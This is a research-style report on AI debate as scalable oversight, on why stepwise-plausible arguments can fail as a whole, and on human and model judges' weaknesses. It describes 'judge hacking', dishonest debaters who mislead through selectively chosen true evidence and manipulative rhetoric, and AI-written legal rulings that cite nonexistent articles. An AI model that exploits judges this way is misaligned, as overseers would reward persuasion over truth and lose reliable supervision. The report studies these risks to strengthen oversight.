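# Arguments that read well step by step but fail as a whole, and the threat they pose to AI debate

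## AI debate, and the difference between a plausible step and a valid argument

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system whose work a person could not fully check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which made the better case. The verdict is used to evaluate the systems or as the reward in their training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

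AI debate relies on the judge's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. Judges mostly read an argument sentence by sentence, accepting or doubting each one. Every sentence can seem plausible even when the argument as a whole doesn't support its conclusion, and a system that learned to write such arguments would win debates it should lose.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both receive a question, and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each system tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows a plain-language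 instruction, such as to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge started with a question too broad to settle and now faces a small factual one, though nobody has listed everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it, with each side choosing the points that help it most. If both sides play well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

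The judge sees little besides the transcript. The systems' internal computation is hidden, and often so is most of the evidence. When a question is about something too large for the judge to examine in full, such as a long document or an enormous image, the debaters reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues insist that each revealed piece be genuine, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown.

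A verdict serves as a training signal, as a win does in Go. The winner receives a reward and the loser a matching penalty, which makes the systems more likely to produce the kinds of statement that won. A single network can play both sides, called self-play, which keeps the opponents evenly matched. Because human judges are expensive, another model learns to predict their verdicts from a sample and then judges most of the debates. After training, a user can take the system's opening answer without holding a debate.

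In this setup, the judge is the training process's only source of information about the truth. If the judge consistently falls for some kind of bad argument, training rewards the systems for producing it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this failure "judge hacking", in which an AI system learns to exploit the beliefs, intuitions and biases that a judge brings to the debate.

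The opponent is supposed to protect against this. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they offer two kinds of support for the claim.

One is theoretical, and their example of counting prime numbers illustrates it. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^20, a little over a million. The judge cannot count them. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half again. After twenty rounds, they are disputing only whether one particular number is prime. The judge needs only to do some addition and check that number. Irving and colleagues prove that, with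 perfect play and an error-free judge of modest computing power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without an opponent, a judge who checks a single system's answers can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

The other support is a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each digit. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

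Language models have since served as the debaters, and often as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies verdicts as reward labels, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which an AI model supplies the feedback. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where one AI system argues unopposed for one answer. A separate line of work uses "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, with no judge.

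### When good steps make a good argument

In the prime-counting dispute, if the total is wrong, some piece small enough for the judge to check must also be wrong. Arguments in ordinary language have no such guarantee, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

A premise is a claim that an argument takes as given. An inference is a move from some claims to a further claim, and the conclusion is the claim that the last inference reaches. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The argument "All toasters are made of gold; all things made of gold are time-travel devices; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. An argument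 can also have true premises and a true conclusion and still be invalid. Every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lived there while he was pope, but it didn't follow that he was a pope, because a Swiss Guard could live there too.

The pope example also shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so exposing the flaw in Alice's argument does not by itself prove Bob's answer. Judges make a false positive error when they accept either a wrong answer or a flawed argument for a right one.

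This report contrasts local fluency with global validity. A text is locally fluent if each sentence is clear, plausible and smoothly connected to the next. An argument is globally valid if its premises, taken together and with their terms keeping the same meaning throughout, support its conclusion. This is somewhat broader than validity in logic, because most debates offer evidence rather than proof, and "support" has to cover both.

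If a deduction's premises are true, every inference is valid and every term keeps its meaning throughout, then each step derives a true claim from true claims, and the conclusion is true however long the chain. So if an argument's premises could all be true while its conclusion is false, either some step is invalid but looks valid, or the defect lies in how the steps fit together and can't be seen in any single step. For example, a word might change its meaning between one step and another.

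Arguments from probable evidence lack even this assurance. For example, this animal is a penguin, so it is a bird, and because it is a bird, it very probably flies. The first step is certain, and the second is reasonable if one knows nothing else about the bird. But the conclusion is false, and a reader who judges the second step knowing only that the animal is a bird cannot notice the error. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar reader, a judge who can understand only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory, such a judge is enough for some games, since an amateur can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people with this limit would be weaker judges.

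### How the whole can fail

The simplest failure is a single false claim among many true ones, and it is the only kind that sits entirely within one step. A conjunctive argument fails if any one of its steps is false, and a mathematical proof is the purest case. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated two more that depended on the construction. The result failed even though the lines around the error were correct.

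A change of meaning is harder to locate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the stock example, an argument that death is happiness. Its first premise is that death is the end of life, and its second is that the end of life is happiness. Each premise is acceptable when read naturally, but "end" means stopping in the first and purpose in the second, so the fault is in neither sentence alone. It is easy to see here because the two senses are far apart and the two sentences are close together. It is much harder to see when the word is "risk" or "significant" and its uses are several pages apart. Vague words also let the meaning shift gradually. One stone is not a heap, and adding a single stone never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a reader can be led by small steps to conclude that a thousand stones are not a heap. Even a careful opponent cannot say which of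 those steps was wrong.

The premises of an argument can each be believable even though they cannot all be true. A proposal for a new bus route might say on page two that the route will pay for itself because the buses will run full, and on page nine that elderly passengers will like it because there will always be free seats. Checking for formal validity won't catch this. Contradictory premises can never all be true while the conclusion is false, so by the standard definition any conclusion follows validly from them. To catch the contradiction, a judge has to compare the claims on the two pages.

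In other cases the text leaves a gap and the reader fills it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two news reports, one placing a police officer at the scene when an attack began and the other reporting his death. Neither report gives the order of the deaths, but readers naturally conclude that he was the first victim. They supply the missing premise themselves, then treat it as something the reports established. Hu and colleagues tested 14 language models on arrangements of individually truthful posts about six news events, and twelve of the models accepted the unsupported rumour more than 65% of the time. A model acting as judge, which reviewed the same posts along with five other models' reports, still accepted more than half of the rumours. The experiment included no opponent with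 a reason to point out the missing premise, so it is evidence about readers more than about debate.

Circular arguments are logically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example, which goes back to Descartes, is a person who believes the Bible because it is the word of God and believes in God because the Bible says that he exists. Each claim follows from the other, but together they give no reason to believe either. A long text can hide a circle that would be obvious in a short one, because each half can look like independent confirmation of the other.

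A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. A ship's mate who writes in the log "the captain was sober today" may be reporting a fact, but later readers will conclude that sobriety was unusual. In the MNIST game reported in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), players could not lie about a pixel, yet the dishonest player still won 11.1% of the six-pixel games by choosing which true pixels to reveal. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict and individually accurate statements don't settle what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

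Finally, an argument may be a good one for a different claim from the one in dispute. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, proof that Calgary is not the biggest city in Canada does not refute the claim that it is the fastest growing. A debater asked whether a medicine is safe for children might show at length that it works in children. A judge who has spent ten minutes agreeing with every sentence may not reread the question and notice that it hasn't been answered.

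### Forty steps at 98%

Even with none of these tricks, length alone can make an argument likely to fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the usual formula and its assumptions. Suppose an argument has N steps, each step fails with probability ε, the failures are independent, and the answer is right only if every step is right. The probability of success is then (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For forty steps, each 98% likely to be correct, this gives 0.98^40, or about 45%. A judge could therefore be justified in calling each step well established even though the argument as a whole more likely than not contains an error.

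| Chance that each step is correct | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

To be 95% sure of all forty steps, the judge would need to be about 99.87% sure of each one. Few claims in an ordinary dispute are that certain, and few readers could tell 98% from 99.87% by feel.

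Philosophers call the same tension the paradox of the preface. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement in a book but writes in the preface that some errors no doubt remain. Believing each statement is rational because the author has reasons for it, and the remark is rational because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. But the statements and the remark cannot all be true. Makinson took the case from a mathematics textbook that Raymond Wilder published in 1952, and the 1982 reprint has three pages of errata, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

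Makinson tentatively distinguishes the claim that each belief in a collection is rational from the similar claim that the collection as a whole is rational, and accepts only the first. Henry Kyburg had taken a related position in 1961, when he rejected the principle that someone who rationally believes each of two things may rationally believe both together. This lets an author keep each of a book's statements as a separate belief, but it doesn't help a debate judge, who must rule on all the steps of a conjunctive argument at once.

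The 45% figure depends on both assumptions, and real arguments often violate them. Some arguments do not need every step. For example, if a debater has two separate forty-step arguments for the same conclusion, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has no errors is about 69%.

Dependence between the steps matters more, and it can raise or lower the figure. Adams and Levine (1975) state a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, whether or not the premises are independent. Forty premises with 2% uncertainty each add up to 80%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 20%. At the other extreme, if all forty steps rest on one dataset and fail exactly when it is faulty, the chance that they all hold is 98%. For forty steps at 98% each, the chance that all of them hold can therefore be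 anywhere between 20% and 98%.

The chance that all the claims are true can be even lower than it would be if they were independent, as Kyburg's lottery example shows. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose is 99% probable. If these claims were independent, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 are true, but the actual chance is zero because one ticket must win.

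Evidence from AI systems suggests that multiplying the success rates of individual steps often underestimates how reliable honest work is. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this formula to language models, arguing that if each token (a word or fragment of a word) goes wrong with some fixed probability, long outputs are almost bound to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that sampling several lines of reasoning from a model and taking the most common answer improves accuracy, which should not happen if errors accumulated at a uniform rate. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of twenty dependent software tasks. Excluding chains that no model passed, the models completed 74% of the rest, 33 percentage points more than the product of the success rates on the individual tasks. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks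 only the final result and the earlier stages on which later work depends, so a chain could pass without every task succeeding. The models were also working as agents, with chances to notice a mistake and recover that a written argument does not offer.

The 98% describes a judge's reliability on steps that arise in the ordinary way, but a debater trying to win can look for the 2% on which the judge errs. Irving and colleagues describe a version of this problem for simulations that involve chance. In a forecast where a price rises or falls by one unit each day with equal probability, for example, a dishonest debater can present forty rises in a row. Each day's movement is plausible, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a trillion. Irving and colleagues left open the question of a natural debate protocol for such cases.

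The opponent, however, can defeat a conjunctive argument by breaking one step. Irving and colleagues want judges to reject an argument for a single demonstrated flaw, even if the rest was convincing. A longer argument gives the opponent more places to attack, but this helps little if neither debater can find the flaw, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### A worked example

Suppose the question before the judge is whether a cancer screening programme has saved lives. A debater argues as follows, with invented figures:

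> (1) Before the programme began, 40% of patients with this cancer were alive five years after diagnosis. (2) Since it began, the figure has been 70%. (3) The scan finds tumours years before they cause symptoms. (4) Small tumours are easier to treat than large ones. (5) Patients in the programme therefore survive longer. (6) The programme saves lives, and more people would die if it closed.

Let the first four sentences be true.

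1. This is an accurate figure. It counts the years from diagnosis, and the phrase "after diagnosis" appears here and nowhere else.
2. This is also accurate, and it uses the same starting point without repeating it. The comparison looks fair because both figures measure the same thing.
3. This reads as support and is really the source of the trouble. Earlier detection moves the start of the count. Take a patient who would have noticed symptoms at 67 and died at 70: she counts as a death within five years. Let the scan find the same tumour at 63, and let her die at 70 all the same. She now counts as a five-year survivor, and she has not lived a day longer.
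4. This is true in general. It invites the reader to supply a missing premise, namely that earlier treatment did in fact prolong the lives of these patients.
5. "Survive longer" has two meanings. If it means living longer after diagnosis, it fits the figures. If it means dying at a later age, nothing so far has established it.
6. This needs the later-age meaning. A reader who accepted sentence 5 in the other sense will feel no bump between the two.

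Epidemiologists call this effect lead-time bias. An opponent who knows about it can reply in one sentence by asking how many people per 100,000 died of this cancer each year before and after the programme began. That number does not depend on when anyone was diagnosed.

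## How human readers judge arguments

The cancer-screening argument has a believable conclusion, smooth sentences and a missing premise. Psychologists have studied how each of these features affects readers, mostly with short arguments and no opponent. Studies of people checking mathematical proofs are closer to what a debate judge does, and an experiment from October 2026 tested manipulative writing in AI debates.

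### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* gives two examples with the same invalid form. The first is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The second is that all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. The fault is much easier to see in the argument about mice.

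The standard experiments come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). In the first, 24 students each read four passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, and decided whether a stated conclusion necessarily followed from each. One passage contained the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. But that conclusion is true in the real world, and students accepted invalid but believable conclusions like it 92% of the time, as often as they accepted valid and believable ones.

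Two further experiments ruled out explanations based on the order of the terms and the wording of the premises. In the third experiment, students were told twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
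|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

The students paid some attention to logic, since they accepted an unbelievable conclusion far more often when it was valid. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* describes two explanations for this pattern. One is that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. The other is that they misunderstand logical necessity, and think a conclusion follows from the premises when it is only compatible with them. The students' own accounts fit the idea that many never checked the logic. Of the 22 who accepted the invalid but believable conclusion in the first experiment, only six mentioned both premises when explaining why, and 14 brought in irrelevant information.

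Later studies found the same effect. In the first experiment of *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), the 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. Researchers still dispute whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or only more willing to call an argument valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a 2010 analysis by Dube and colleagues challenged every existing theory by suggesting that the apparent loss of ability came from unsuitable statistical methods. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* reports a similar result for if-then arguments, where believability seemed to change people's willingness to accept an argument but not their accuracy.

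A debate judge accepts bad arguments whether belief in the conclusion only lowers the judge's standard or stops the judge from checking, but the two problems need different remedies. In the first case, a stricter standard would keep out more bad arguments, though the judge would also reject more good ones. In the second, the judge needs a reason to go back to the premises.

### Longer arguments on disputed questions

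Logic problems differ from most debates because they concern settled questions, such as whether cigarettes are addictive. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, used 75-word arguments about contested political questions such as abortion, gun control and fracking. They asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight claims, then had them rate one argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence, and some relied on an authority's endorsement. Others were inconsistent, with one statement supporting the conclusion, the next opposing it and a third supporting it again.

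Readers rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones, and the inconsistent ones 0.66 points above the appeals to authority. So they penalised inconsistency, but less than they penalised a weak type of evidence. Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest that readers overlooked the conflict between statements because each statement was strong on its own. However, the statements did not strictly contradict each other, since they could all be true, and a reader might reasonably take such an argument as an honest admission of a drawback.

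Prior belief affected ratings more than the quality of the argument did. Ratings differed by about 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale, and by 1.45 points between the good arguments and the appeals to authority. In an earlier experiment by Deans-Browne and Singmann, the effect of belief was about 2.5 times that of quality. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

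This can be rational. Someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false also has grounds for suspecting any argument for it. A judge who knew that death rates had not fallen, for example, would be right to look harder at the screening argument. But debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone. On those questions the judge's prior belief may be little more than a guess, and a debater assigned the more believable answer starts with an advantage unrelated to the argument.

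### Ease of reading

Readers also take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones true about as often as chance. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought unfamiliar sayings more accurate when they rhymed. For example, people rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when people were told to separate a saying's wording from its content.

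These experiments tested single statements, so they provide direct evidence about local fluency but only indirect evidence about whole arguments. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* comes closer by comparing valid arguments with ones that only look valid on the surface. When participants judged by belief, real validity raised their endorsement by 0.72 and the imitation raised it by 0.55. Much of their apparent sensitivity to logic was therefore sensitivity to surface cues, which a writer can supply without the logic.

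Making arguments harder to read might slow judges down, but it may not help them catch errors. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, people solved more trick problems when the problems were printed in a faint font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

### Missing premises and mathematical proofs

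A reader who joins two statements has to supply whatever connects them. In the police-officer example, readers supplied an order of deaths that neither news report had given. Readers may favour arguments they agree with because these arguments call up their own knowledge, which then feels like part of the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested this by having 112 people rate arguments and then take a surprise memory test. If readers were embellishing arguments they agreed with, they should have remembered more supporting statements that had never appeared. Belief again had a larger effect on the ratings than quality did, but its effect on memory varied between arguments. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues conclude that people may rely on their beliefs only when the memory task is hard. Readers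 may still supply missing premises, but this doesn't explain why they favour arguments they agree with.

Mathematical arguments make a cleaner test because experts can usually say exactly which premise is missing. Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, gave 13 undergraduates a short argument that the square root of n grows without limit as n grows. The argument shows that each square root is larger than the one before, then concludes that the sequence tends to infinity. Every line is true, including the conclusion, but the last step needs the premise that every increasing sequence tends to infinity. That premise is false because 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on increases forever without reaching 1.

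Only six of the 13 students rejected the argument, and only two of those had a sound mathematical reason. When the researchers then asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected the argument. Most of the students could see the gap once someone pointed them to the inference, and in a debate the opponent can do that.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, found a similar improvement. Eight undergraduates read four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one was a proof. Another instead proved the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is. The students' first judgments were right 46% of the time, which is about chance. By the end of the interviews, after rereading and answering questions, they were right 81% of the time. They had tended to focus on surface features such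 as the algebra rather than on whether the argument established the theorem.

Experts check arguments differently from novices. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they checked purported proofs. The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out what would justify each step. *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) observed eight mathematicians doing the same task. When they doubted a step, they sometimes proved it themselves and sometimes reasoned informally or tried examples. Their checking also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the proof, which could favour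 an AI system that can write like a professional.

Expert mathematicians can disagree about whether even a short proof is valid. *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis et al., 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about the validity of one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. Those who accepted the proof usually still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards for how much a proof should spell out. The result is still a warning for AI debate, because a debater who finds a gap in an argument must also persuade the judge that it matters.

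### Manipulative writing in AI debates

AI-written reasoning can sway people even about common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human judgments of plausibility. Average ratings rose when people read a model's argument in favour and fell when they read its argument against.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulative writing still works when two sides argue. Its debates used four detective stories with known solutions. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each presented facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The 369 human judges each read one debate and earned a bonus for siding with the debater who accused the culprit.

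Most judges read a debate in which one side's accusation and rebuttal used a tactic aimed at a known bias. In the anchoring version, that side kept returning to an early fact as the standard for weighing everything else. Other versions used technical jargon, greater length, or a fallacy such as a false dilemma or a straw man (a distortion of the opponent's claim). Half of the manipulated debates favoured the correct answer and the rest favoured the wrong one.

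Across all four tactics, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show which tactic works best.

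The result is less clear than the title suggests. The longer arguments contained an additional relevant reason with supporting facts, which a judge may properly give weight to. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, which selected for tactics likely to work. The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used the tactic (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In the unaltered debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, only second speakers gained from manipulation, although just 72 judges read the unaltered versions.

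The experiment also did not test whether an opponent's reply would undo the effect. The opponent's turns were unchanged from the original debate, so nobody answered the manipulated text. A live opponent could have pointed out the false dilemma or explained that the jargon added nothing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a general warning about rhetoric might make judges suspicious of both sides without helping them find the truth. The 88 judges who could later say which side had used a manipulative style had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no better at identifying the culprit (52% compared with 51%). Judges also reported noticing bias in nearly half of the debates that contained none, and those familiar with a tactic were no less susceptible to it.

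Pointing to specific evidence looks more promising. In one story, a necklace disappeared from a bedroom where a guest's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel had large pockets and an opportunity to take it. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons. The numbers are small, and judges who had already solved the mystery would naturally mention the carpet.

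Judges were also more accurate when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each story always had the same speaking order, so the stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier.

### An expert panel and three AI-written rulings

Experts can also be misled at first. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a ruling on a sample case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three language models under exam conditions, and the official examiners marked the rulings. The rulings looked formally correct and well written at first glance, and the examiners initially thought they were legally valid.

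All three models failed. Passing required 50 marks out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The examiners gave GPT-4.1 and Claude seven out of ten for language, but gave all three models zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude's ruling contradicted itself and cited articles that did not exist. GPT-4.1's ruling addressed a legal problem that was not in the case. The examiners described the individual statements in both rulings as simple and formally correct, but found the reasoning as a whole hard to follow because it lacked logical structure.

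The models are now old, but the readers' response matters more here. Karp and colleagues did not measure the first impression, so nobody knows how many examiners shared it or how strongly. Still, the examiners were specialists who knew they were marking AI-written work, and they corrected themselves. Their marking scheme required separate scores for the provisions, the facts and the logic, which may have helped. A debate judge who is asked only to name a winner is not prompted to assess these separately, and usually knows less about the subject than these examiners did.

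### Judging other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. They therefore expect people to be lazy and biased when producing arguments, but more demanding when assessing someone else's. If they are right, experiments on people reasoning alone underestimate how well people would judge a debate.

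In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche and colleagues, 2016), participants wrote arguments for their answers to logic problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among participants who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier, more often when their answer had been wrong.

People can be better at criticizing others' arguments than their own and still not be good enough to judge a debate. The students in the belief-bias experiments and the undergraduates checking proofs were evaluating arguments that someone else had written, and both groups often accepted invalid ones. This is compatible with Mercier and Sperber's theory, since readers have most reason to be demanding when they are resisting a conclusion. In a debate, the opponent always has that reason, but the judge may not. The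 theory therefore supports giving the judge an opponent's criticism more than it supports trusting the judge's own.

It also predicts that people should reason better when they can argue with one another. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* compared people solving syllogisms alone with people solving them in groups. Groups got about 81% of the valid syllogisms right, against 68% for individuals, but only 70% of the invalid ones, against 74% for individuals. Discussion helped people recognise good arguments but not reject bad ones, and belief bias persisted in the groups. No one in these groups was assigned to attack the argument, as an opponent in AI debate is.

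## How model judges assess reasoning

A language model usually does most of the judging in debate training. Researchers have tested these judges on small changes of wording, logic puzzles, physics solutions, mathematical proofs and court cases. The tests have no opposing debater, so they measure how well a model checks an argument unaided.

To use a model as a judge, a researcher writes a prompt containing the question, the argument and a criterion, such as whether the reasoning is correct. The model replies in text, often with reasons, and a program extracts the verdict, which can be a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two arguments. Some prompts also include a reference solution or a marking scheme. A debate judge normally has neither, since a supervisor who already had the right answer would not need a debate. Because a model's verdict can vary, researchers often run the same prompt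 several times and take the most common verdict.

### Stability and responsiveness

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still not be following the argument. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate two abilities in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let T be an edit to that text. Stability is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when T changes only the style. Responsiveness is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when T changes the substance in a way that changes the correct verdict.

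Chen and colleagues report stability and responsiveness separately because two kinds of useless judge would both average 0.5. A judge that approves everything has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, and a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has the opposite scores.

The judges had to assess whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Edits of substance either widened what the sentence covered, for example by turning "some" into "all", or made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Style edits reordered clauses, changed the formatting or made the wording more formal. One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported. After their review, 246 edits of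 substance and 96 of style remained. Edits that only added length were excluded because the three people could not agree that they were harmless, so the stability figure does not cover length.

The seven judges were all small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues report testing them in four domains, which they do not name. Each judge gave a score, and the researchers set its pass mark to keep its stability at 0.90 or above. Otherwise a judge could have looked more responsive just because its verdicts were less stable.

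Average stability was 0.945 and average responsiveness was 0.319. The table shows how often the judges changed their verdict after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
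| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges reacted to substance, changing their verdicts about six times as often after edits that mattered as after edits that didn't. But they missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered the verdict. Even the most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%, and Llama 4 Scout missed 91%.

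Part of the gap between the two averages comes from how they were measured. Requiring high stability reduces responsiveness somewhat, and a judge may lower its score after an edit without crossing the pass mark. The scores from one judge, GLM 4.7 Flash, were so close together that only two pass marks were usable.

How well judges respond also depends on the kind of edit. Chen and colleagues predicted before the experiment that judges would miss deleted hedges and conditions, because the sentence still reads fluently and shows no sign of the deletion. All seven judges were indeed less responsive to added certainty (0.262 on average) than to added coverage (0.383). But the lack of visible signs can't be the whole explanation, because judges caught deleted conditions more often than a widened population, and they usually missed added intensifiers, which are visible in the text.

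A judge with this weakness could miss a claim that shifts between steps. A debater might first say that a finding may hold for some patients, then later rely on it as if it held for patients in general. An opponent could point out the shift by quoting the two sentences side by side.

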